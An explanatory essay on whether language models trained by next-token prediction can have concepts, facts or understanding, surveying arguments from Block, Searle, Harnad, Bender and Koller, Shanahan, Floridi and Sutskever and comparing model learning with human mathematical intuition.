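# Whether a next-token predictor can have concepts, facts or understanding, and how it compares with human mathematical intuition

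## What next-token prediction is, and what the dispute is about

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that reads and writes text. Its core is a neural network, which processes the input using billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers set the weights by training, not by writing in rules of grammar or arithmetic. The first and longest stage of training has a single task, next-token prediction, in which the model receives some text and must assign a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text the model works with, a word or part of a word.

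People disagree about what a system can learn from predicting the next token. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that it learns which words tend to follow which, and nothing about the things the words describe. Others think that continuing text well enough requires concepts, knowledge of facts and at least some understanding. Some of them add that people learn much of their mathematics in a similar way, by seeing worked examples until the right step just comes to mind.

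### The training task

Given the text "36 + 59 =", a model partway through training might give "95" a probability of 0.60 and spread the remaining 0.40 over "85", "94", "105" and the rest of its vocabulary (assuming, for simplicity, that "95" is one token). The training program scores the prediction by its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "95", the loss is −log₂(0.60), or 0.74 bits. A model that gives "95" a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.07 bits, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 6.64 bits. The loss is roughly the length of the message needed to tell somebody who has the same model which token came next. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses this link between probability and message length to measure how much text a model has stored.

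After each batch of text, the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that batch. To illustrate the scale, Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text.

The loss measures how well the prediction matches the training text, not whether the arithmetic is correct. If the text had said "36 + 59 = 85", a higher probability for "85" would have lowered the loss. The loss also doesn't depend on how the model reaches its prediction. A model that has memorised this one line and a model that adds the units and carries the one can both score 0.07 bits here. Telling them apart requires testing them on sums that the training text did not contain.

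Nearly all current language models are transformers. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains this design for philosophers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens' vectors to a token's vector, giving more weight to the relevant ones. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can pick up information from "class". After the final layer, the last token's vector reflects much of the preceding text, and the model turns it into probabilities for the next token. To generate text, the program uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

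### What developers add after prediction

The first stage produces a base model, which is good at continuing text and not much use for anything else. Given "What is 36 + 59?", it may well continue with another question, as an exam paper would. Post-training changes this. Millière and Buckner describe how developers first train the model further on selected examples of prompts with good responses, then adjust it towards the kinds of answer that human raters ranked higher. For mathematics and programming, developers also let the model attempt problems, check the solutions automatically and strengthen whatever led to correct ones. This training no longer selects the model for matching what a human author wrote next.

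A second addition is the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. For the sum above, it might write that 6 and 9 make 15, put down the 5, carry the 1, and so on. Writing these steps can help the model compute the answer. A single pass through the layers allows only a fixed amount of computation, but each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next pass, so it can build on earlier results. The written steps may not match what happened inside the network.

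Many systems now also put the model inside ordinary software. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, calls this software the harness, meaning the code that builds the prompts, calls outside tools and tracks the state of a task. A system that sends "36 + 59" to a calculator gets 95 without the model doing the addition, so anyone making a claim about what "the AI" understands has to specify whether they mean the model or the whole system.

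"It only predicts the next token" is a poor argument on its own. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from that training task that a system doesn't reason. Anyone who makes this inference leaves out post-training and treats the training task as a full description of what the system does. Millière and Buckner seem right, but their point gives no reason to think that any particular model *does* reason. Finding that out requires studying the trained model.

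### Concepts, facts and understanding

People arguing about language models often conflate three claims, which Beckmann and Queloz (2025) separate in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

The weakest claim is that a model has concepts. A concept here is an internal state that groups the different appearances of one thing or property and that the system uses to think about it. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, which may appear in a model's input as "San Francisco's most famous landmark", as "the iconic 'International Orange' bridge", in another language or in a photograph. The model has to connect all of these to the same bridge.

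A system holds a fact if it is in a state that represents something as true and guides its answers across different wordings and uses. For example, a model could give the sentence "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" a high probability simply because that string of words is common. If the model held the fact, it would have linked Jordan to basketball in a way that also affected its answer when asked who might help a school team with its shooting.

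Understanding also requires a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another, which shows in the ability to explain, apply and extend them. Beckmann and Queloz use the word "understanding" for all three levels and call this one "principled understanding". This level is closest to what a teacher means by "understanding".

A system can have concepts and facts without understanding. Suppose a program has an internal state that becomes active for "12", "twelve", "a dozen" and "XII", and that it uses whenever it answers a question about that number. Suppose it also stores the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 as 144 separate entries. It can correctly answer that 7 × 12 is 84 and that 12 × 12 is 144. It cannot answer 13 × 12, because nothing in it represents the fact that 13 × 12 is one more twelve than 12 × 12, which makes 156. The program has a concept of twelve and many facts about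 twelve, but it does not understand multiplication.

Some philosophers would deny that the program has even the concept of twelve. They hold that a concept consists largely of its connections to other concepts, so a state with so few connections is at best a much poorer version of the human idea of twelve. Further tests on the program would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what concepts are.

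A more basic question underlies all three claims. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) asks whether a model's behaviour comes partly from internal states that stand for things, or entirely from memorisation and a kind of randomised table look-up. Yetman argues that models do have internal states of this kind, but deliberately leaves open whether they amount to concepts, knowledge or understanding.

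### A machine that only looks things up

The idea of a table that can hold a conversation comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who used it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. The number of exchanges that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines a large and clever team that goes through them all and records on tape every one in which one party's replies are sensible. When a questioner types a first sentence, a machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the questioner replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The replies would be as good as the team could make them, but Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence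 of a toaster", since any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

Block knew that nobody could build the machine. He discusses a rough estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's talk takes about a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. A reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes his argument and maintains that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence. Block was tentative about what the machine lacks. He spoke of a "richness" of information processing, suggested that it might have to do with applying abstract principles, and wished that he could say more.

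A language model doesn't have enough storage to literally be this machine, though sceptics often have something like it in mind. Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small transformers on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model can retain information about them only by memorising it. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Other methods give lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports an earlier estimate of 2 bits from models that learned invented biographies, falling to 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000.

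If the higher figure carries over from small models to large ones, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Its 15 trillion tokens of training text take up about 7 terabytes, nearly two thousand times as much. Text compresses well, but even tenfold compression would leave it about two hundred times too big for the model to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports an estimate that a model would need around a trillion parameters, and a hundred passes through the data, to memorise all the isolated facts in Wikidata, a public database. All of these amounts are tiny compared with 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

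A model could still contain small lookup tables. There are only 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, and a model could store every answer, so a correct "95" is weak evidence that it calculated the sum. For ten-digit numbers there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, more than any current model could store. A model that reliably got such sums right would have to be doing something other than looking them up.

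Millière and Buckner add that language models demonstrably produce text that was not in their training data. But they also describe a more careful sceptic, who says that models blend memorised examples rather than look them up in a table. Such a model would do well on cases close to its training data and badly on cases further away. Evidence that superficial rewording can severely reduce a model's performance is consistent with this view. The view is much harder to dismiss than the lookup-table one, and storage limits alone do not rule it out.

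### Looking inside a model

Researchers can examine how a language model produces its answers, which Block could only imagine. Subject-verb agreement, an example Millière and Buckner discuss, illustrates four terms that recur in this work. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", because the subject is plural even though the nearest noun is singular. A *feature* is a direction in the model's internal activity that stands for some property of the input, such as the subject being plural. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read such a property off the internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test for use with an *intervention*, in which they deliberately change the internal state and check whether the output changes as predicted. In one experiment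 they erased the information about singular and plural, and the model got worse at choosing the verb. A *circuit* is a set of model components that together carry out one procedure, and researchers have found circuits for subject-verb agreement too.

### Intuition, and why mathematics is the test case

The comparison with people usually starts from intuition, a judgment that comes without conscious steps. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career studying how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein, who spent much of his studying experts whose intuition works, both endorse a definition by the psychologist Herbert Simon. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. An early study he co-wrote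 estimated that chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at a glance.

People often cannot say what they are recognising. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing an infection before the blood tests came back positive, but who could not at first explain how. A small child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to list the differences. This reminds people of a language model, which also picks up regularities from examples without anyone spelling them out. The resemblance is a little awkward for both sides of the dispute. Recognition can be described as a cue calling up a stored answer, which also describes Block's machine, yet nobody concludes that chess masters are unintelligent. Part of the reason may be that expertise seldom consists of recognition alone. Klein's fire commanders recognised a plausible plan and then imagined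 carrying it out to see whether it would work.

Like Simon, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought intuition was central to expertise, but he saw it as holistic, whereas Simon broke it down into stored patterns. *Expertise and intuition* finds empirical weaknesses in both theories and proposes a third, which starts from how experts' memory is organised.

Kahneman and Klein say that skilled intuition develops only when the environment offers reliable cues and the person has enough opportunity to learn them. Mathematics does well on both counts, because it is about as regular as a subject can be and students can find out whether their answers were right. A review they cite lists mathematicians among the professions with genuine expertise, and stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among those without it.

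This also makes mathematics a good place to compare people with language models. Mathematicians report relying on intuition to judge, for example, which statement is likely to be true or which approach is worth trying, and a proof or calculation can then show whether the intuition was sound. Researchers have also studied how children learn to count and calculate for decades, so the human side of the comparison does not have to rest on introspection.

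An intuitive answer needs checking even when it feels certain. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but about half the students at top American universities, and around 90% at less selective ones, gave the first answer that comes to mind, 10 cents. In an older study, statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, made errors when they judged by intuition how large a sample an experiment needed.

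## The view that predicting text gives form without meaning

Sceptics about language models usually start from the training data. A model learns from written words, and predicting the next token involves only those words. The model therefore seems to lack grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing it is about. Philosophers made this argument about computers decades before language models existed, mostly through thought experiments.

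### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for handling Chinese characters. As van Duijn and colleagues retell it, people outside pass in questions, and the man follows the rules to pass out fluent answers without understanding any of them. Searle thought the man was doing everything a computer does when it runs a program. He concluded that syntax, the handling of symbols by their shape, is not enough for semantics, their meaning.

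The room's rule book can contain any program, so the room doesn't need the impossibly large store of conversations that Block's machine does. With enough lifetimes, the man could work through a transformer's multiplications by hand. Searle's argument assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does. Many critics reject this assumption, arguing that the man is only one part of a system that might understand Chinese as a whole. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and leave the room, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

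In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned this into a problem about learning. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The entry for "horse" leads to the characters for "animal" and "hoof", whose entries lead only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad assumes that definitions can pass meaning from one symbol to another but cannot create it, so some symbols must connect to something outside the language, such as perception. His argument doesn't require every word to have its own connection, because someone who has learned a few hundred Chinese words by other means can learn many more from the dictionary.

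Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied this reasoning to language models in a thought experiment. Two castaways live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, which has never been on land, taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. Eventually it starts answering in place of one of the castaways. It handles small talk well, but when the other castaway asks for help fending off a bear, it fails because it has never had contact with the things the words refer to.

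The bear example is now the weakest part of the story, because current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. A sceptic can fairly reply that their training text is full of such advice, whereas the octopus had only two people's conversations to learn from. But that suggests the octopus may have failed because it had too little text, which wouldn't show that text is the wrong thing to learn from.

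Bender and Koller have a better argument, based on their definition of meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU*, they define it as the relation between a linguistic form and a communicative intent, which is roughly what the speaker wants to get across. Training text contains the forms but not the intents. They argue that nobody can learn a relation from examples of only one side of it, however many there are. By this argument, the octopus would not understand the messages even if its reply about the bear were perfect.

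They also limit the claim to systems trained *only* to predict strings. Most current chatbots have also had post-training, and many have learned from images, so strictly speaking the argument doesn't cover them. Whether the extra training supplies the missing meaning is a separate question.

### Knowing the next word and knowing the fact

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, makes a related argument about facts in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. Alice then asks a simple chatbot and gets the same answer. She might say that both of them knew the answer, and Shanahan asks whether "knew" means the same thing in the two cases.

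He compares three prompts. A model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", a line about Frodo Baggins going home after the ring was destroyed with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". To a person, the first is a fact about the physical world, the second is a fact about a novel, and the third is barely a fact at all. But the model has the same task each time, to produce the words likely to come next, given what people have written.

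Shanahan concludes that knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone who knows the nursery rhyme, for example, knows that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but there is no fact *that twinkle twinkle little* for them to know.

On this account, the model lacks Bob's ability to find out whether he is right. Bob can look at a map, ask somebody or argue it out, and he can change his mind. For Shanahan, something counts as a belief about the world only if its holder can revise it in light of evidence from the world. He accepts that a model "encodes" knowledge, as an encyclopaedia does, but if Alice said that Wikipedia *knew* where Burundi was, she would be speaking figuratively. This standard is stricter than the previous section's definition of holding a fact, which did not require the ability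 to check it.

The rhyme shows that these are two kinds of knowledge, but a model could have both. It might predict "Burundi" because training has left it with something like a map of central Africa. Shanahan considers this possibility and rejects it. He thinks the mechanisms inside a bare model, whatever they turn out to be, cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. This is the most questionable step in his argument, since he makes a claim about the mechanisms before anyone has looked at them. A later section covers what researchers have since found about how models store facts.

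In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that he is asking when it is appropriate to use a word, in the spirit of the later Wittgenstein. Critics have often taken him to mean that a model is just a next-token predictor and so could never believe anything, but he rejects that reading. The word "belief" fits best in situations such as when somebody asks whether a pot is full of water and somebody else goes to look, which a simple chatbot cannot do. The word becomes a little more appropriate with each ability the chatbot gains, such as seeing, retrieving web pages, running code or controlling a robot. Many assistants in 2026 already have several of these abilities, so by Shanahan's standard they have a better claim to beliefs than a simple chatbot does.

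### Borrowed meaning

A sceptic also has to explain why a system that deals only in words gets so much right. Millière and Buckner report an answer from the philosopher Titus (2024), who argues that a model's sensitivity to statistical properties of words best explains its behaviour, without reference to what the words mean. People write "Paris" near "France" because of what those words mean to them, but once that pattern is in the text, the pattern alone could account for what the model does. Since this is a claim about the best explanation, experiments can count against it. If researchers changed one internal state and the model began to treat Paris as an Italian city in every respect, from its language to its currency before the euro, an explanation based on which words occur together would look much less plausible.

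Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that models get around the grounding problem without solving it. The people who wrote the training text had connected their words to the world by seeing snow, grasping objects and making claims that other people could challenge. This left regularities in their writing, which a model can exploit without having made the connections itself. Floridi and colleagues call this "epistemic parasitism".

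They set it out formally using the mathematics of relations. Let h be the situation of a person with a question. P_human(h) is the set of propositions that a suitably idealised person could draw from reliable texts on the matter, and P_AI(h) is the set that a person would read out of the model's answer. The answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

so that the model adds nothing that reliable texts do not support. Otherwise it has hallucinated. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers, it put a proposition into P_AI that was not in P_human.

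This standard measures support from approved texts, which isn't the same as truth. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a customer-service chatbot at Klarna, a payments company, that answered a question about Python programming. The answer could be correct and still count as a failure, because nothing in the company's documents supported it. A model that repeats a mistake from its approved texts also counts as sound under this standard.

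Floridi and colleagues' diagram of the two routes to an answer has an arrow for experience, running from the person to the world, but no such arrow on the model's route. The mathematics does not prove that the diagram should be drawn this way. They argue for leaving the arrow out because people can move from the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" to the city itself, whereas a model learns only that people say this sentence in certain contexts. This is close to Shanahan's point about Burundi. Floridi and colleagues add that the model doesn't even interpret its own output, since the human reader takes the string to be about Paris.

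Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, object that people also lack direct contact with most of what they know about. Historians today, for example, have never met Julius Caesar. Gomes and Shyam say that existing knowledge can serve as evidence for further knowledge without anyone going back to the original observations. Text contains a great deal of knowledge, so a system could learn about the world from it.

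Floridi and colleagues answer arguments like this by saying that "inheritance is not possession". The historian can learn about Caesar from books because she already knows what people, knives and blood are. Another difficulty is that Gomes and Shyam take knowledge to be justified true belief, so a model can acquire knowledge from text only if it can have beliefs, and Shanahan denies that a bare model has any. Gomes and Shyam's reply seems to rebut the claim that knowledge always needs direct contact with its object, but it doesn't establish that a model is the kind of thing that can know.

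### Reference through a community

Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

One reply draws on the view of the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam that a name refers to something because of its history. Somebody gives a person or thing a name, others pick it up, and each use links back through earlier ones to that first naming. A speaker can therefore refer to the thing while knowing very little about it. Someone who has come across the name of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano and believes he was a painter has a false belief *about Peano*. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply this view to language models. As Millière and Buckner describe the argument, the words in the training text already have the right history, so a model's words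 could refer to the same things if the model counts as part of the linguistic community.

However, Kripke also required the speaker to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who calls a cat Napoleon is using an old name, but is not talking about the emperor. It is unclear whether a language model can intend anything.

Millière and Buckner survey several ways around this. Koch (2025) says that a model doesn't need the intention, because its developers built it to reproduce past patterns of use, which provides the same continuity. Pepp (2025) drops the requirement for people as well as models, pointing out that people sometimes refer to things involuntarily, and argues that mechanical repetition can be enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) treat models as a cultural technology whose output gets its meaning from the human writing it was trained on.

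These accounts explain old names better than new ones. Suppose a model draws a castle out of typed characters and names one of the towers. No earlier speaker used that name for that tower, so the model cannot have inherited the reference. Lederman and Mahowald, who raised this problem, suggest that a model might have intentions if they best explain its behaviour. Pepp proposes that a model might have a more basic capacity to have a particular thing in mind.

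If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their reply answers the claim that a model's output is meaningless, but it doesn't show that the model understands anything. A printed atlas refers to Burundi without understanding geography. Borg (2025) accepts that a model's sentences have meaning by deference to the human community, but denies that the model has meaning of its own, of the kind that conscious understanding requires.

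### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) make the bolder reply that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, a view known as conceptual role semantics. "Justice" has no clear object to point to, and "perpetual motion machine" cannot have one, yet both are meaningful. People use these relations whenever they write, so text is a rich source of evidence about them. On this view, Harnad's circle is not a problem, because a learner who could keep the whole dictionary in mind at once, along with how people use every word in it, would be learning what the words mean.

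Next-token prediction might teach only correlations between words, rather than those relations. For example, "perpetual motion machine" often occurs near "patent" and "impossible". But its conceptual role includes the inferences that such a machine would run forever without fuel, that a working one would therefore overturn a law of physics, and that an inventor who claims to have one is mistaken or lying. A system could learn the correlations without being able to make these inferences. Millière and Buckner think it is still unclear whether models have the conceptual roles or only simulate them.

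They also point to problems with the theory. Ned Block, who invented the conversation machine, developed a version of it in the 1980s, but questioned whether a concept's role *is* its content or only helps to determine it. If a concept's meaning depends on its relations to all other concepts, changing one concept could change the meaning of all the others. Block's version also included links to perception and behaviour, which a model trained only on text doesn't have in any straightforward way.

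Floridi and colleagues accept that a model's internal states are systematically related, but deny that these relations give the states the meaning that human concepts have. They argue that human conceptual roles rest on bodily experience and on the practice of giving and asking for reasons, while a model has only "shadows of meaningful human language use". They also think that taking part in this practice requires conscious agency, so skill at drawing inferences could never be enough. People who reject that requirement will want to know which inferences the model gets wrong. If it got none wrong, it would be hard to say what its states' conceptual roles lacked, even if the model lacked a body or conscious agency.

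### States selected for tracking the world

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière take a third approach, in which meaning comes from training. They call the difficulty the vector grounding problem because language models work with vectors, whereas Harnad wrote about symbols. Their answer draws on a theory of what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another.

The standard example is a state in a frog's nervous system that becomes active when a fly passes, and sometimes when a bee does. Many philosophers say the state is about flies because evolution selected it for its function of helping the frog catch them. On this view, the frog makes a mistake when a bee sets it off. If the state were about whatever causes it, it would be about flies-or-bees, and the frog could never be wrong.

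Training also selects internal states, keeping the ones that improve the score. Next-token prediction seems to select them for matching text, mistakes included. A state that tracked the true sum of two numbers would be less useful than one that tracked what people write, because it would help only where the writers got the sum right. Millière and Buckner, citing Butlin (2021), say that prediction does not look like a suitable objective for giving states the function of tracking the world.

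Mollo and Millière answer that post-training, unlike prediction, could give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world. When human raters favour accurate answers, training keeps internal states partly because they help produce answers that are true of the world. Floridi and colleagues report that Mollo and Millière also think prediction alone might be enough in limited domains where researchers have found internal states that track the world.

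Shanahan is less impressed by post-training. Asked to complete "Boris Frump is a", where Frump is an imaginary controversial politician, a base model might produce high praise or a crude insult, since both are common in the text. After training on human ratings, it might say "a well-known politician". Shanahan thinks the model is still producing likely words, with a bias towards those that raters would approve of. A rater who doesn't check an answer may reward a false one that sounds right. Floridi and colleagues, too, consider any tracking that results second-hand, since it depends on text that people had already connected to the world.

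Mathematical training avoids part of this problem. When a program checks the model's solutions, a state that helps the model get the right sum is useful because the sum is right, not because a rater likes it. A sceptic could object that the program only compares strings of digits, but natural selection was indirect too. It favoured frogs that ate, without directly testing whether they had identified flies. If that is enough to give a frog's state a function, checked arithmetic seems a reasonable candidate for doing the same for the model's states for numbers, though not for its states for bears.

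### What images and actions change

Many current models train on images as well as text, as if the octopus had also seen photographs of bears. This undermines the premise that the models have seen only linguistic form. Whether training on images also gives them grounding depends on which kind of grounding the sceptic requires.

In 2022, Shanahan questioned whether a model's description of an object is caused by that object. A model shown a picture of a dog may say "This is a picture of a dog" because of the dog, or because of the kennel next to it, which often appears in pictures of dogs. The model has learned which words go with which images, and this correlation need not depend on the dog itself. Shanahan allowed that talk of belief would be less problematic for a system that made guesses about an image, had them checked and learned from its mistakes.

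Floridi and colleagues discuss an experiment by Wu and others (2025), who trained models on data with separate tokens for the surroundings and for words. A matching scene made the right word easier to predict, beyond what word co-occurrence would explain. The researchers traced this effect to particular parts of the attention mechanism, and performance fell when they disabled some of them. So these models were using information about the scene to choose the word. Floridi and colleagues also cite findings that models trained on images respond to some of what a picture shows, but differ from people on matters such as what one could do with an object.

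Floridi and colleagues do not accept that any of this is grounding. They argue that an image file is another representation made by people, so a model that links "Paris" to a pattern of pixels has linked one representation to another. They say much the same about robots, which process data from sensors. This seems too strong, because human brains also work on signals, such as those from the retina and the skin, and have no other access to the world. Floridi and colleagues reply that human perception is a rich, continuous experience, closely tied to action and social life. That may be true, but then their objection is about experience, and better cameras would not answer it.

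Action makes more difference to Shanahan's version of the argument. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a system that deletes a file, then tries to open it and fails. The failure is feedback from the world on the system's use of the word "delete", and resembles checking whether the pot is full. They add that the feedback mostly arrives as text, and that it changes the model's weights only if developers use it for further training. They know of no test of whether such actions change how a model represents what words mean.

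If Mollo and Millière are right that the history of selection determines whether a model's states are about the world, then images and a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient for such states. A text-only model could have them if its training had selected them for tracking the world, and a robot could lack them.

### Numbers

Mathematics is a difficult case for the view that symbols must connect to things in the world, because nobody can point to the number seven. Van Duijn and colleagues list "prime number" among the concepts that perception does not directly ground. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. We can check whether 91 is prime by arithmetic alone. Dividing it by 2, 3 or 5 leaves a remainder, but dividing it by 7 gives exactly 13, so it is not prime. The answer depends only on relations between numbers, and text can state those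 relations in full. If Piantadosi and Hill are right about any concepts, they should be right about mathematical ones.

Shanahan makes a similar concession about logic. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever those words mean. So a model's lack of access to the world is no grounds for denying that it can reason. Shanahan worries instead that a model imitating valid arguments may produce invalid ones, whereas each step of a theorem-proving program follows the rules of logic. This worry is about reliability, and we can address it for a particular proof by checking that proof.

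The sceptic can answer that number concepts begin with collections of things. As a later section describes, a child meets three as three cups or three stairs before meeting it as a symbol in a sum. On Harnad's account, a word can connect to the world through other words. "Prime" depends on "divide", and "divide" can be explained by sharing sweets equally, so the chain ends in objects that a child can handle. Floridi and colleagues cite Dove (2024) for a more general version of this argument. Dove thinks that language lets people reason about abstract matters far beyond what they have perceived, but acknowledges that this ability depends on a bodily foundation, which language models lack.

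This is a plausible account of where human number concepts come from, but it is less convincing as a requirement for all number concepts, because text contains collections too. Three words in a row are three things, and a model receives the words themselves, not a description of them. Harnad's learner could never find out from the dictionary what a horse looks like, but could work out the Chinese numerals from the page numbers, because the pages are in numerical order. That learner can already count, though, and an untrained model cannot. Experiments are needed to find out whether training gives a model more than a set of familiar sums. Even a model that had connected its numerals to collections of tokens would have no such connection for "horse" or "Burundi", because horses and countries do not themselves appear in text.

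## The view that predicting text well requires a model of what it describes

Some argue that a system that predicts text well enough must have learned something about what the text describes, because the words on a page depend on things that aren't on the page, such as who committed a murder or what two numbers add up to. Sceptics reason instead that prediction involves only words, so a model trained to predict can learn only about words.

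### The last page of a detective story

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave the best-known version of this argument in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA. They spoke in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Alan D. Thompson published a transcript as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Sutskever imagines a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective announces that he will reveal the murderer, whose name is the next word. Grammar is enough to predict that the word will be a name, and the names used earlier narrow it to a list of suspects. To do much better, the reader has to follow the plot. Sutskever concludes that the better a model predicts text, the more it understands the text.

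He calls text "a projection of the world". People write what they do because of what happened to them and what they want and believe, so a model that captures the regularities in their writing ends up representing whatever produced it. His early evidence was a small network that OpenAI trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its artificial neurons came to track whether a review was positive or negative.

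Sutskever also points out that models trained only on text can say that red is more similar to orange than to blue. He thinks that information about how things look leaks slowly into text, so a model may need trillions of words to learn what a person learns by looking. A person hears about a billion words in a lifetime. The colour example doesn't settle much, because a sceptic can say the model has learned only that "red" and "orange" turn up in similar sentences.

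In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, describe a physics student questioning an old professor, who thinks in silence before answering. The transcript contains only the question and the answer. They argue that if the answer is original, a model that predicts it the first time it appears must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. This seems right if the model predicts the physics, but much of the answer will be ordinary English, which a model could predict fairly well from how professors talk.

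Predicting text can require more ability than writing it. A textbook author can pick the primes 83 and 97, multiply them and print "8051 = 83 × 97". A model that has read only "8051 =" has to find the factors to predict what comes next, which is harder than multiplying them. So learning from human text doesn't obviously limit a model to human ability. Sutskever rejected that limit in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

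Geoffrey Hinton, who taught Sutskever and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, makes a stronger claim. He says that to be really good at predicting the next word, "you have to understand what's being said. That's the only way." *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, quotes this remark. Its author reports doing a lot of "glorified autocomplete" himself in research meetings, replying as a well-trained chatbot would. If researchers can often give a fitting reply by association, then understanding isn't the only way to predict well, at least in an ordinary meeting.

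Hinton would probably not see that as a difference between people and models. R&D World quotes him as saying that he introduced a small language model in 1985 as a theory of how people learn what words mean, and that people understand language in much the same way as today's large models. In WNYC Studios' radio interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, a writer objected that writing feels deliberate, unlike riding a bike. Hinton asked him to imagine being halfway through a sentence when a word comes to mind because it fits. This is close to Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition, but it doesn't explain how the writer decided what to say.

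### Compression, worked through

Sutskever also made the argument in terms of compression. A model's loss is roughly the length of the text once it is compressed using the model's predictions, so better prediction means better compression. He thinks compressing text very well requires finding whatever hidden structure it has.

Addition makes this easy to check. There are 90 million eight-digit numbers, so there are about 8.1 × 10¹⁵ ordered pairs of them. Huang mentioned an estimate that the world has between 4 trillion and 20 trillion useful tokens of text. Even if all 20 trillion tokens were used for eight-digit sums, at ten tokens a sum, they would cover only about one pair in 4,000.

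Suppose a model is given "48207316 + 35916842 =". If it has only memorised sums, this one is almost certainly not among them, so it has to guess from about 180 million possible answers. Its prediction loss on the correct answer, 84124158, is then about 27 bits, compared with almost zero for a model that can add.

The procedure is also far smaller than the list. School addition needs the result for each pair of digits, with and without a carry, which makes 200 cases. Each result is a number from 0 to 19, so the table fits into less than 900 bits, plus a short instruction to work from right to left. The list, at 27 bits per answer, would take about 27 million gigabytes, while a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3.6 gigabytes by the storage estimate in the first section.

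Some facts about places compress in a similar way. If there are 195 countries, there are 18,915 pairs of countries, each with a distance and a direction. A latitude and a longitude for each country, 390 numbers in total, are enough to approximate all of these. So a model that has to answer many questions like "Which country is south of Rwanda?" would benefit from storing something like a map. But the name "Burundi" doesn't follow from a rule, so the model has to memorize it.

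This shows what the best short description of the text would contain, but not that training finds it. A model could estimate the size of an eight-digit sum to within 1% and always get the last digit right. For the sum above, that would leave about 168,000 candidates, and identifying the right one would take about 17 bits, so the model would have saved 10 of the 27 bits without being able to add. Small networks sometimes go from memorising sums to a general procedure, as a later section describes, but finding out whether a particular large model does so requires studying that model.

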